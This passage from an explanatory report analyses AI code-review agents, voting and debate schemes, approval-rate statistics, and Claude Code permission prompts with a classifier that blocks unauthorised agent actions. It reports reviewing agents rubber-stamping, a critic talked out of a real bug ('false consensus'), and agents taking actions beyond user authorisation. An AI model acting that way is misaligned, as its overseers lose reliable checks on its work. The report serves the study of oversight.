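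With so many comparisons, some would look significant by luck, so the researchers adjusted the p-values upwards. The adjusted value was 0.001 for Claude's review of GPT-5.5's drafts and 0.022 for GPT-5.5's review of its own, both well below the usual threshold of 0.05. It was 0.046 for the harm that GPT-5.5 did to Claude's drafts, just under the threshold.

When GPT-5.5 wrote and Claude reviewed, 104 programs passed, against 96 with the roles reversed. The two orders gave different outcomes on 18 problems, 13 of which favoured Claude as the reviewer, but the adjusted p-value was 0.144. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that one order produces better final programs. The evidence that review improved GPT-5.5's drafts is much stronger.

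The researchers also read some of the cases, and in one, GPT-5.5 discarded a working solution based on a sorted list and wrote a new design that failed. In their reading, Claude more often repaired one fault and kept the rest of the program, though they didn't measure how often either model rewrote a draft. One of Claude's fixes only removed formatting marks that had stopped the grader from reading the program. If many of GPT-5.5's drafts failed for that reason, 71.6% understates how good they were, and review caught fewer real bugs.

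### A different reviewer or a stronger one

The two cross-model orders used the same pair of models, so the reviewer was equally different from the writer each time. Yet one order improved the drafts and the other made them worse. The more likely reason is that the models differ in strength, since Claude solved 91.4% of the problems unaided and GPT-5.5 only 71.6%. Earlier work by Olausson and colleagues, which the researchers cite, also found that repair helped most when a stronger model repaired a weaker model's code. A strong writer also leaves a weaker reviewer few failing drafts to fix and many working ones to break.

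Review also helped when the model stayed the same. GPT-5.5's review of its own code raised the number of passing programs by 15, while Claude's review raised it by 21. Self-review achieved about 70% of the improvement at half the additional cost. Claude's lead of six programs could be due to its different blind spots, its greater strength or chance, and the paper reports no test of the difference. Distinguishing the effect of different blind spots from that of greater strength would take two more reviewers, a model from another company that is no better than GPT-5.5 and a stronger model from OpenAI.

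Claude's self-review may have added nothing because Claude had already checked its work. Claude averaged 86 seconds per draft, compared with 39 for GPT-5.5. Lu and colleagues give the same explanation for strong models, but neither study proves it.

A stronger second reviewer can be as useful as a weaker, independent one, even if it misses many of the same bugs as the first reviewer. Suppose the first reviewer misses 30% of bugs. Adding an independent reviewer that misses half of all bugs would reduce the share that gets through to 15%. Adding a stronger reviewer that misses only 15% of bugs would let through at most 15%, even if the first reviewer also missed all of those bugs, because a bug gets through only when both reviewers miss it. In Yang and colleagues' tests, replacing one Claude model with a stronger successor likewise raised recall far more than merging reviews from different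 models of similar strength.

But even strong reviewers from several companies can fail when a change rests on a mistaken assumption. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), ten current models, including GPT-6 Astra, each reviewed 2,180 implementations that the ten models had written. Half were wrong, and each wrong one was paired with a correct one that the same model had written for the same request. Seven reviewers, including all four Claude models, accepted 77–95% of the wrong implementations. The three OpenAI models accepted fewer of these but also rejected 41–58% of the correct ones.

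No reviewer's catch rate exceeded its false alarm rate by more than 15 percentage points. By the definition used here, that is close to rubber-stamping, even for the strict reviewers. The paper's conclusion applies only to reviewers with the information they had in the experiment. If they couldn't have learned that an assumption was false, a different model wouldn't help, and the team would do better to give the reviewer more of the context behind the request.

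The cross-model results support choosing a reviewer at least as strong as the author. If the reviewer is the stronger model, though, the team may do better to have it write the code. Claude working alone passed two more problems than GPT-5.5 with Claude as its reviewer, at about half the cost. If the strongest available model is already the author, the team can have it review its own work in a new session or use a weaker model from another family as the reviewer.

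GPT-5.5's 13 regressions are not a good reason to rule out the weaker model. They occurred because the reviewer's program replaced the draft automatically, so the author had no chance to reject a false alarm. A reviewer that could run code might also have noticed that its rewrite was broken. But contest problems fit in one file and come with an exact specification, so they don't show how either model would handle a large repository. Newer models have since replaced both, and they may compare differently.

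A team can measure how much two candidate reviewers' misses overlap by running both on the same known bugs. If each reviewer misses 30 of 100 bugs, and 20 of those are the same bugs, the correlation between their misses is (0.20 − 0.09) ÷ 0.21, or about 0.52. The second reviewer then catches only 10 of the 30 bugs that the first one missed.

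## Using several reviewers and making them disagree

A team that runs several reviewing agents has to combine their verdicts into one decision. It can count the verdicts as votes or have the agents challenge each other's reviews before anyone edits the code.

### Counting votes

Suppose three reviewers each have a catch rate of 70% and a false alarm rate of 10%, like the hypothetical reviewer in the first section, and make their mistakes independently. If one rejection is enough to reject a change, a defective change gets through only when all three miss the defect. That happens 2.7% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3), so the combined catch rate is 97.3%. But a sound change needs all three approvals, which it gets only 72.9% of the time, so the false alarm rate rises to 27.1%.

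A majority rule rejects a change if at least two of the three reviewers reject it:

*catch rate = 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 + 0.7³ = 0.441 + 0.343 = 78.4%*

For sound changes, the same calculation with 0.1 in place of 0.7 and 0.9 in place of 0.3 gives a false alarm rate of 2.8%.

These figures assume the reviewers err independently, but models often shared mistakes in the previous section's experiments. The last two columns below assume that the three reviewers vote identically on half of all changes and independently on the rest, which gives their verdicts a correlation of 0.5.

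| Rule | Catch rate, independent | False alarm rate, independent | Catch rate, half shared | False alarm rate, half shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 70% | 10% | 70% | 10% |
| Reject if any of three rejects | 97.3% | 27.1% | 83.7% | 18.6% |
| Reject if at least two of three reject | 78.4% | 2.8% | 74.2% | 6.4% |

When the three reviewers share half their verdicts, the team still pays for three reviews but gets half the benefit of each rule. Rejecting on any objection adds 14 percentage points to the catch rate instead of 27. The majority rule adds 4 points instead of 8 and removes half as many false alarms.

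A majority vote also catches more bugs than a single reviewer only if each reviewer catches more than half of them. At low effort, Claude Opus 5.5 caught 33% of the defective changes in Shen and colleagues' experiment. Three independent reviewers with that catch rate would reach a majority on only about 25% of defective changes, fewer than one reviewer would catch alone. No voting rule can separate defective changes from sound ones if the reviewers reject at random. If each of three reviewers rejects a random 5% of changes, rejecting a change when any of them objects stops 14% of the defective changes and 14% of the sound ones.

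Jain and colleagues' minority veto, which needed four rejections from 14 judges, is a compromise between the two rules in the table. Under all such rules, the reviewers' reasons have no effect on the outcome. If one reviewer shows that 40 orders produce an empty third page in the online shop, and two others approve the change without mentioning that case, the change passes under the majority rule.

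### Weighing reviews instead of counting them

In multi-agent debate, several models answer the same question, read each other's answers and revise their own, usually before a final vote. An agent's reasons can therefore change the outcome, but the computation required grows quickly because every agent reads every other agent's messages. *MARS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes reducing this computation with an arrangement modelled on academic peer review. An author agent writes an answer, and several reviewers assess it without seeing each other's reviews. Each gives a verdict, a confidence score and a justification. A meta-reviewer then reads all the reviews, makes the decision and, if it rejects the answer, tells the author agent what to fix.

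Wang and colleagues tested MARS on science, general knowledge and arithmetic questions, but not on code. MARS was about as accurate as debate and used roughly half as many tokens, the pieces of text that models process and providers charge for. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o-mini scored 48.3% with MARS, using 7,903 tokens per question, and 47.5% with debate, using 17,083. The same model working alone scored 43.3% using 677 tokens, so MARS scored five points higher but used almost 12 times as many tokens.

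They also gave the reviewers contrasting personalities, such as conservative and aggressive. This lowered accuracy in 11 of 15 combinations of model and question set and raised it in three. When the author was right, aggressive reviewers often made needless criticisms that led the meta-reviewer to overturn correct answers. The models were old, but Jin and Chen's experiment showed a similar problem, with more demanding prompts leading models to reject more correct code.

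### A reviewer and a critic

*Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026) lets reviewing agents respond to each other but uses only two. The second agent attacks the first agent's review rather than the code.

1. The main agent writes the code.
2. A reviewer reads it, lists its findings and gives a verdict.
3. A new critic, with the same information, assesses whether each finding is real and whether the reviewer missed any bugs. It then agrees or disagrees with the review.
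4. If the critic disagrees, the reviewer answers with a revised review, which goes back to the critic. They continue until they agree or reach a limit of five rounds.
5. Only then does the main agent edit the code, and a new review of the edited version begins.

The code doesn't change during steps 2 to 4. In the shop example, the reviewer might report both the page-count bug and a failure to handle a negative number of orders. The critic could point out that no customer can have a negative number of orders, and the reviewer could drop that finding before the coding agent makes an unnecessary edit.

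The process ends only when the reviewer finds nothing on its first attempt and the critic immediately agrees. If the critic persuades the reviewer to drop its only finding, the change still goes back to the main agent. The rule is cautious, but it can prompt the agent to edit code that was already correct.

Qiu and Gill first tested the method on 105 programming-contest problems from LiveCodeBench, 57 of them classed as hard. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5 for every role.

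| Method | Problems solved | Hard problems solved | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 77% | 35 of 57 | 1 |
| The author reviews its own code | 77% | 35 of 57 | 1 |
| One reviewer | 77% | 36 of 57 | 2 |
| Two independent reviewers | 75% | 34 of 57 | 3 |
| MARS, with three reviewers and a meta-reviewer | 82% | 39 of 57 | 5 |
| Adversarial Review | 87% | 43 of 57 | 3 |

One sentence in the paper reports 85% and 43 hard problems for MARS, but the improvements it states match the table's figures of 82% and 39.

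One reviewer was no better than none, and a second independent reviewer didn't help. Adversarial Review solved 91 problems, compared with 86 for MARS and 81 for no review. The lead over MARS could easily be luck. Even if Adversarial Review solved every problem MARS did plus five more, McNemar's test would give a p-value of 0.06. The lead of ten over no review is stronger evidence, though Qiu and Gill don't report how many problems each method solved that the other missed.

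Some of the improvement may come from extra rounds of revision rather than from the critic. With one or two reviewers, the main agent edited its code once, and MARS allowed at most two rounds, while Adversarial Review kept returning the code until a review passed at the first attempt. A single reviewer with as many chances to send the code back might have done better than 77%, but Qiu and Gill didn't test that.

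### When agreement replaces checking

Contest problems test whether review improves a program. To test the reviews themselves, Qiu and Gill used *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026), a benchmark built from 350 merged pull requests and the comments human reviewers left on them. An AI judge, GPT-5.2, decides which of a reviewing agent's comments match a human comment. The agents saw the diff and a description of the problem, and nobody edited the code.

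On 100 pull requests, Adversarial Review had the lowest F1 score.

| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| Adversarial Review, original prompts | 0.457 |
| One reviewer | 0.495 |
| MARS | 0.501 |
| Two independent reviewers | 0.503 |
| Adversarial Review, revised prompts | 0.533 |

Qiu and Gill describe two cases that suggest why the original version did badly. In one, the reviewer reported a real bug along with two or three tentative concerns. The critic, which was supposed to filter the review, accepted all of them and added another speculative bug. A formatting step then turned each point into a separate comment, and the judge classified three of the five comments as fabricated.

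In the other case, the reviewer approved a change and the critic pointed out a real bug, which the researchers confirmed by hand. The reviewer answered with a general argument about the file and cited no code. The critic gave in, and the final review left out the bug. MARS caught the same bug, perhaps because its reviewers had no chance to talk each other out of a finding.

Qiu and Gill call this false consensus, in which agents agree without enough evidence. It is especially misleading in an approval, because the record shows that a second agent examined the change and agreed. A team that reads only the final verdict would count two checks and miss that one agent had found the bug and then withdrawn the finding.

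The two cases show how the method can fail but don't measure how often it does. The benchmark may also exaggerate the drop, because it uses human comments as the answer key. Kumar's judging rules include a "plausible" category for correct comments that match no human comment, but only the matches raise the F1 score. The judge is imperfect too. Kumar compared 30 of its classifications with a separate application of the same rules and found 83% agreement. In a further check, a different AI judge agreed with it on 79% of 127 comments.

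### Three permitted replies

The revised version has the same two agents, but the critic chooses among three replies instead of two. Each reply tells the reviewer what to do next.

| Critic's reply | What the critic must provide | What the reviewer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Agree | Nothing further | Keep every finding unchanged |
| Disagree with evidence | Code that contradicts a finding | Revise the finding to fit that code, or drop it |
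| Disagree with a concern | A reason to doubt a finding, but no contradicting code | Cite code that confirms the bug and keep the finding, or cite code that refutes it and drop the finding |

The last reply is the most demanding for the reviewer, because the reviewer can no longer answer a doubt with a confident assertion or drop a finding just because the critic called it speculative. The middle reply requires the critic to supply the code and the reviewer to respond to it. Agreement requires no citation, but it stops the reviewer from merging or deleting findings as the discussion ends. Under all three replies, the reviewer must add any bug it missed that the critic reports.

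That last instruction would probably have preserved the bug finding that the critic dropped. It is less clear that the new rules would prevent the noisy review. If the critic again agrees with every tentative concern or adds a speculative bug, the reviewer has to include them. The rules reduce the noise only if the critic uses its new option to demand evidence.

They also suit some bugs better than others. The reviewer can cite the line that divides the shop's orders by twenty. But if the critic suggests that a file outside the diff already checks the customer number, a reviewer that sees only the diff can't cite any code for or against the finding. Outside this benchmark, the reviewer should be able to cite the rest of the repository or the output of a test.

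The revised prompts raised F1 from 0.457 to 0.533, the best score of the five. Qiu and Gill wrote them after inspecting failures on the benchmark, then scored them on 100 of its pull requests. They report no test on held-out pull requests, although Kumar's benchmark contains 350, so the new prompts may suit these examples better than others. They made only one revision, which limits this risk. They also give no confidence interval for the lead of 0.038 over a single reviewer.

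Reviewing agents can leave a dispute for a person to settle, which removes the pressure to reach a joint verdict every time. *Multi-Agent Adversarial Code Review* describes a system for a company's 22 services in which one agent reports findings and a second, acting as the developer, tries to refute them with evidence from the code. The second agent marks each finding as valid, invalid or ambiguous, and ambiguous findings go to a person. In nine consecutive pull requests, it confirmed 101 findings, dismissed 8 and left 3 for people.

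The reported false positive rate of about 7%, over more than 500 pull requests, is the share of findings that the second agent dismissed, so it depends on that agent's accuracy. If the agent recognised only half of the false findings, the actual rate would be about 14%. People check a sample of the dismissals, which can reveal real bugs that the agent dismissed but not false findings that it confirmed. The description does not include a figure for recall.

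### Results on real repositories

Qiu and Gill's largest experiment used all 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. The main agent worked in Claude Code with full access to its tools and followed written instructions for each method. Adversarial Review solved 376 problems (75.2%), MARS solved 363 (72.6%) and the agent without a review procedure solved 358 (71.6%). Adversarial Review used about 4.5 times as many tokens as the agent without a review procedure.

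One success involved a bug in Matplotlib, a library for drawing charts. Clearing a chart also discarded the settings that hid some of its axis labels. The other two methods restored the settings afterwards, and their fixes failed the tests. In Adversarial Review, the reviewer initially made the same mistake, but the critic caught it. The main agent then stopped the settings from being lost, with a fix less than half as long.

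The same process made things worse on a task to add an option for writing tables in the astronomy library Astropy. The reviewer asked what would happen if someone read a table separately, and the critic didn't object that this was outside the task. The main agent made extra changes to handle that case, and the result failed the tests. The agent without a review procedure had passed with a smaller change.

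The experiment used the original prompts with two replies, so it doesn't test the revision that improved the reviews on SWE-PRBench. It also can't isolate the effect of the critic. There was no version with a single reviewer, partly because each full run took an estimated 300 hours or more. Adversarial Review also instructed the agent to write a plan, covering the cause of the problem and alternative fixes, and to have it reviewed before writing any code. The other methods had no such step, so some or all of the 18 additional problems could be due to planning.

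The benchmark itself has faults. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models had not solved consistently. Engineers found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests require a function name that the description never mentions, so a correct fix can fail. With at least 82 faulty problems, a difference of 18 is weaker evidence of better code than it would be on a clean benchmark. OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or descriptions from memory. Such recall probably inflates the scores more than the differences between them, since all three methods used the same model. The research institute Epoch AI labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its results page, *SWE-bench Verified*.

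Qiu and Gill used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as author, reviewer and critic on all three benchmarks. Newer Claude models have since replaced it, and a stronger reviewer may leave less for a critic to find. In Yang and colleagues' tests, a second agent added little to GPT-5.6 Sol's first review and roughly doubled the cost. A critic from another model family might also catch mistakes that Qiu and Gill's critic shared with the reviewer.

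### Another reviewer after a unanimous approval

In Loki Mode, a coding agent made by Autonomi, three reviewers examine each change in parallel without seeing each other's findings, according to the project's *Quality Gates*. If all three approve, a fourth reviewer argues against the change. The document calls this an anti-sycophancy check, where sycophancy means a model's tendency to tell others what they want to hear.

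Another of its documents, *Quality Control Reference*, explains that reviewers may reinforce each other's findings instead of examining them critically. Keeping the three reviews separate already prevents this. A fourth reviewer is still useful because all three may have missed the same bug independently, for instance if they use the same model or trusted the same false comment.

The rule therefore depends on the first three reviewers sharing mistakes and the fourth not sharing them. If three reviewers with the rates used above check 100 changes, 20 of them defective, and their mistakes are independent, they unanimously approve about 59 changes, of which on average only 0.5 are defective. Unanimous approval is then the team's best evidence that code is sound, and reviewing those changes again is mostly a waste. If the reviewers share half their verdicts, they unanimously approve about 68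 changes, of which 3.3 are defective, so a fourth reviewer has more to find.

The fourth reviewer, the devil's advocate, needs more than a hostile prompt to find the remaining defective changes. If it rejected half of them and 30% of the sound changes, it would stop between one and two defective changes and reject about 20 sound ones. A team could avoid most of those false rejections by letting the devil's advocate block a change only if it gives an input that makes the code fail.

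*Loki-Mode Quality Gates*, from another project, describes a related rule that scores agreement on more than unanimity. Identical verdicts count for 30% of the score, similar wording in the justifications for 30%, and similar confidence and similar numbers of reported issues for 20% each. A severe score can trigger a devil's advocate. But three careful reviewers may approve a simple, sound change in similar words, with high confidence and no findings, so the score can't distinguish justified agreement from false consensus.

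Neither project's documentation gives a catch rate for its rule. Autonomi's *Loki Mode* acknowledges the tool has no independent benchmark result. It calls the reviewers' verdict a judgement rather than proof, and bases its headline result on checks that others can repeat, such as whether the tests ran and passed. Assigned personalities had weak results in MARS, so a fourth reviewer is more likely to help if it has something the first three lacked, such as a different model, more of the repository or the ability to run the code.

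## What an approval rate says about review quality

A team's review records show each verdict but not whether it was right. The approval rate is the easiest figure to calculate from these records, but it depends on the code as well as the reviewer. A rate near 100% therefore doesn't necessarily indicate rubber-stamping, nor does a moderate rate necessarily indicate careful review.

### Where the rate comes from

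Every approved change is either sound or defective. Sound changes make up 1 − *p* of all submissions, and the reviewer approves 1 − *f* of them. Defective changes make up *p*, and the reviewer approves the 1 − *s* that it fails to catch. Adding the two groups gives the approval rate, *A*, by the same formula as for Jain and colleagues' judges:

*A = (1 − p)(1 − f) + p(1 − s)*

For the hypothetical reviewer in the first section, this is 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.72 + 0.06, or 78%. The table compares that reviewer with four other hypothetical reviewers.

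| Case | Defect rate | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Approval rate | Defective share of approved changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reviewer | 20% | 70% | 10% | 78% | 7.7% |
| Catch rate halves | 20% | 35% | 10% | 85% | 15.3% |
| Approves everything | 20% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 20% |
| Rejects 22% of changes at random | 20% | 22% | 22% | 78% | 20% |
| Competent reviewer of better code | 5% | 70% | 2% | 94.6% | 1.6% |

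When the catch rate halves, the defective share of approved changes doubles, but the approval rate rises by only seven percentage points. Rearranging the formula shows why:

*A = (1 − f) − p(s − f)*

If all the code were sound, the original reviewer would approve 90% of it. Defective changes lower that rate by *p(s − f)*, which is 0.20 × 0.60, or 12 points. Because 20% of changes are defective, a 35-point drop in the catch rate raises the approval rate by 7 points. If only 5% were defective, the same drop would raise it by less than two points.

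The approval rate depends more on the reviewer's false alarm rate than on how many bugs it catches, because sound changes usually outnumber faulty ones.

### One rate, several explanations

The reviewer that rejects 22% of changes at random has the same approval rate as the original reviewer. It approves 78% of both sound and defective changes, so a fifth of the changes it approves are defective, the same share as if nobody had reviewed the code. A normal approval rate therefore doesn't prove that a reviewer is checking anything.

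Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, examined the automated gate that their company, Lumivate, uses to pass or fail test conversations with its AI agent for food and drink orders. In one set of 381 conversations, the gate failed 121, or 32%, all because the agent had returned no response. It passed all 144 conversations in which the agent responded but a language model had noted possible quality problems, because nobody had connected the gate to the model's quality assessment. The 32% failure rate might therefore make the check seem stricter than it was.

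A high approval rate is equally weak evidence of rubber-stamping. The competent reviewer in the last row approves 94.6% of changes because few of them are defective and it raises few false alarms. It still catches 70% of the defective changes, and fewer than 2% of the changes it approves are defective.

A rise in the rate is no easier to interpret. If the original reviewer's approval rate goes from 78% to 85%, any one of three changes could explain it.

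| What changed | Approval rate | Defective share of approved changes |
|---|---|---|
| The catch rate fell from 70% to 35% | 85% | 15.3% |
| The false alarm rate fell from 10% to 1.25% | 85% | 7.1% |
| The defect rate fell from 20% to 8.3% | 85% | 2.9% |

In the first case the reviewer got worse, in the second it got better, and in the third the coding agent improved. Making the reviewer stricter in response to the higher approval rate would be right only in the first case.

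The approval rate can also stay the same while review gets worse. If the catch rate halves and the false alarm rate rises from 10% to 18.75%, the reviewer still approves 78% of changes, but a sixth of the approved changes are now defective. A new prompt that makes the reviewer quicker to object but worse at finding real faults could have this effect.

### Working back from the rate

Epidemiologists have the same problem with imperfect medical tests. The share of people who test positive depends on how many are infected, how many infections the test catches and how often it gives a false positive. Lewis and Torgerson (2012), in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*, point out that this leaves three unknowns and only one observed number. Code review has the same three unknowns, and a team can measure each of them separately:

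- For the catch rate, it can run the reviewer on changes with known bugs, such as seeded faults.
- For the false alarm rate, it can run the reviewer on changes that people have examined closely and judged sound.
- For the defect rate, it can have people examine a random sample of all submitted changes, including both approved and rejected ones.

Any two of these, together with the approval rate, determine the third. If a team knows *s* and *f*, it can calculate the defect rate with a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening. With *R* for the share of changes that the reviewer rejects, or 1 − *A*, the formula is:

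*p = (R − f) ÷ (s − f)*

For the original reviewer, this is (0.22 − 0.10) ÷ (0.70 − 0.10), or 20%. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) derive the estimator in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* by solving the formula for positive tests, which has the same form as the one for approvals. The estimator fails when a test flags infected and uninfected people equally often, because the denominator is then zero. For the random reviewer, it gives zero divided by zero, since that reviewer's rejection rate would be 22% whatever the state of the code.

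A team worried about rubber-stamping usually wants to know the catch rate instead. The same equation gives:

*s = (R − (1 − p)f) ÷ p*

Suppose the approval rate has risen to 85%, and the team has confirmed that the defect rate is still 20% and the false alarm rate still 10%. The catch rate is then (0.15 − 0.08) ÷ 0.20, or 35%, so the reviewer has got worse.

Even if the false alarm rate is unknown, the defect rate and the rejection rate together limit the catch rate. A reviewer can't correctly reject more changes than it rejects in total, so the catch rate *s* is at most the rejection rate divided by the defect rate, *R ÷ p*. If 20% of changes are defective and the reviewer approves 97% of all changes, it catches at most 15% of the defective ones. A high approval rate is therefore strong evidence of poor review if the team has separate evidence that much of the code is defective.

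These measurements are needed because the approval rate can differ from the share of sound code. The original reviewer approves 78% of changes when 80% are sound, but those figures are close only by coincidence. If the defect rate doubled to 40%, the same reviewer would approve 66% of changes when only 60% were sound. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) analyzes an AI judge with these same error rates. The judge's approval rate overstates quality when less than 75% of the work is correct and understates it when more is.

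### When the correction is unreliable

The catch rate and false alarm rate are also estimates, and errors in them can make the corrected rate unreliable. Edwards and colleagues apply the formula to a survey in East Africa, where 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. In a separate study, the test had caught 94.1% of infections and wrongly flagged 3.1% of uninfected people. The corrected estimate is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from near zero to nearly 10%.

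Most of that uncertainty comes from the false positive rate, because the separate study included only 32 uninfected people. A team that tests its reviewer on hundreds of known bugs but only a few correct changes would have the same problem estimating its reviewer's false positive rate.

The result also becomes less stable as *s* and *f* get closer. Statisticians call the difference between them Youden's J. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the margin of error can grow sharply when J is small. For the original reviewer, J is 0.60, so an error of one percentage point in the rejection rate moves the estimated defect rate by 1.7 points. In the BOBA experiment on mistaken assumptions, no reviewer had a J above 0.15. At 0.15, the same error moves the estimate by almost seven points.

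A reviewer's published accuracy may not apply to a team's own code. Lewis and Torgerson warn that a medical test's accuracy depends on the population and advise caution with manufacturers' figures. The same caution applies to reviewing agents, whose recall in Yang and colleagues' tests was lower on proprietary code. If a team assumes a 10% false alarm rate measured elsewhere, but its reviewer rejects only 8% of changes, the formula gives a negative defect rate, which is impossible. The assumed rate must then be wrong for that team's code, unless the sample is so small that chance could explain the result.

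The correction does not help when a reviewer rejects nothing and nobody has measured its catch rate. In another of Zhang and colleagues' batches, the gate passed all 100 conversations, although human review found 23 distinct defects. When *R* is zero, the Rogan–Gladen estimate is zero or negative for any reviewer that does better than chance.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that, without independent data, a gate that never fails anything provides no information about the true defect rate. A separately measured catch rate would be such data. If the reviewer's catch rate could be zero, 100 approvals in a row are no evidence that few of the changes were defective, but they are good evidence of this if the reviewer is known to catch 70% of defective changes like the team's own.

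The ordering agent's gate also shows that a model may have noticed problems even when everything passes. In a later set of 220 conversations, the model noted a suspected bug in 125, but the gate failed none. A team whose reviewer approves everything should first check that a serious finding can lead to a rejection. The company ran the study itself, the study doesn't involve code review, and one analyst identified the 23 defects. However, the missing connection between the model's findings and the gate doesn't depend on that analyst's judgement.

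In principle, a team could avoid labelling any changes by comparing two reviewers. Lewis and Torgerson describe a method by Hui and Walter that applies two imperfect tests to two populations with different infection rates. For code, a team would run two reviewers on the changes from two projects. There are six unknowns: each project's defect rate, and each reviewer's catch rate and false alarm rate. Each change falls into one of four groups: rejected by both reviewers, by neither, by only the first, or by only the second. The group sizes provide three independent numbers per project, which is just enough to solve for the six unknowns.

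However, the method assumes that the two reviewers make their mistakes independently, and language models often miss the same bugs. When both reviewers approve a defective change, the method would often count it as sound, so it would probably overestimate both catch rates. It also works badly when the two projects have similar defect rates.

### Why only the first verdict counts

All these calculations use first-pass verdicts. In a loop that runs until approval, like the one Lopopolo describes, the final approval rate is always 100%, excluding abandoned changes.

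Repeated review can also let an unfixed bug through. Suppose a coding agent keeps resubmitting a change without fixing its bug, and the reviewer has a 30% chance of missing the bug each time, independently of its earlier verdicts. The reviewer has a 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34.3%, chance of rejecting the change three times in a row, so the change passes within three tries 65.7% of the time.

| Submissions allowed | Chance that the unrepaired bug gets through |
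|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 2 | 51% |
| 3 | 65.7% |
| 5 | 83.2% |
| 10 | 97.2% |

If a project gave every change up to three tries under these conditions, the original reviewer would approve 93% of them. Of the approved changes, 14% would be defective, compared with 7.7% after one try. With unlimited tries, the reviewer would approve everything and the review would have no effect. Real verdicts on the same code are unlikely to be fully independent, since a reviewer that recognises a bug once will often recognise it again. If the reviewer always gave the same verdict on the same code, the chance of a defective change being approved would stay at 30% regardless of the number of tries.

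Coding agents usually try to fix what the reviewer reports, and a successful repair makes the change better. But if an agent writes a new draft after each rejection, extra attempts don't make an approval more trustworthy. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) makes this argument about programs that models rewrite until they pass tests. A wrong program is as likely to pass the tests on the tenth attempt as on the first. More attempts increase the number of tasks with an accepted program, but not the chance that an accepted program is correct.

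More attempts can even make the overall result worse, because the tasks that need them tend to be hard. On a hard task where 60% of an agent's drafts are defective, the original reviewer would approve 54% of them, and a third of the approved drafts would be defective.

Stroebl and colleagues let models write up to 200 programs for each task in HumanEval, then ran a larger set of hidden tests on the programs that passed the original tests. When they assigned a penalty for accepting a wrong program, the best limit was often fewer than ten attempts, even if computation was free. The argument applies to any checker that sometimes accepts faulty work, although the models are now old and the checker was a set of tests rather than a reviewing agent.

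A team must also decide which verdict to count as the first. On Lopopolo's team, some of the agents' reviews run locally, so the first verdict recorded on a pull request may not come from the first review of the code. If earlier reviews and repairs had reduced the defect rate from 20% to 8%, the original reviewer would approve about 85% of the pull requests, the same rate as if its catch rate had halved. To make its approval rates comparable, the team would have to record the verdict on the earliest draft or always record it at the same later stage.

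### Permission prompts in Claude Code

Anthropic has interpreted a high approval rate in its coding agent, Claude Code, as a sign of inattention. Claude Code can ask the user for permission before it runs a command or modifies a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accept 93% of these prompts, and constant clicking leads to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the rate at 97% and argues that a rate this high suggests many users approve reflexively.

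The same formula applies if *p* stands for the share of commands that a user should refuse. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, so even a careful user would approve nearly all of them. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a user who caught 90% of those and refused nothing else would approve 99.9% of commands. That is higher than the actual rate of 97%, so the approval rate alone is not enough to conclude that users aren't reading the prompts.

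The rise from 93% to 97% is just as ambiguous. Users may have become less careful, or Claude may have proposed better commands. The mix of prompts may also have changed, because more users were setting rules that allow certain commands to run without a prompt.

Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. This shows that users don't approve everything, but not that they read plans more carefully than commands. Users may reject a plan because they want a different approach, and they may have far more reasons to do that than to refuse a routine command.

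An experiment provides better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study, and during each session one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

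This measures the catch rate directly, unlike the approval rate. It is strong evidence that these testers often approved commands without checking them. The decline over a session fits Anthropic's explanation that testers grew fatigued, although those who reached 50 prompts may have differed from the rest in other ways.

Ordinary users may be more careful than the testers, whose mistakes in the test environment couldn't damage their own projects. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what, which may have made them more attentive than usual. Anthropic used the results to justify replacing most prompts with "auto mode", in which an AI classifier decides which commands to block, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly.

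Even if ordinary users did catch 13.6% of dangerous commands, we couldn't tell from the 97% approval rate what share of Claude's commands are dangerous. If users never refused a safe command, the Rogan–Gladen formula would put that share at 0.03 ÷ 0.136, or 22%. If they refused 2% of safe commands, the share would be about 9%, and if they refused 3%, it would be zero.

The classifier is an example of a strict checker with a high approval rate. In Anthropic's earlier tests, it blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in ordinary use by employees and 83% of a set of 52 actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. If 1% of actions were unauthorised in this way, it would approve 98.8% of all actions, which is more than the users approve, but it would still catch a far larger share of the dangerous ones. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different sets of actions, but the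 classifier also did much better than the users on the commands in the later experiment, blocking 89% of them.

Anthropic makes the opposite inference about Gusto, a payroll company that uses auto mode. It cites blocked actions in about 10% of Gusto's sessions as evidence that the classifier is "doing real work". But a classifier that blocked actions at random could produce the same figure. To tell the difference, someone would have to check how many of the blocked actions were dangerous.

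## Setting warning thresholds for verdict statistics

A change in a reviewing agent's approval rate is easy to measure and gives a team reason to investigate whether the agent has stopped checking, though the rate can't prove that it has. To use the rate as a warning, a team needs to know the normal rate and have a rule for how far it can move before someone investigates. Other companies' figures are a poor source for the normal rate.

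### Published figures from deployed reviewers

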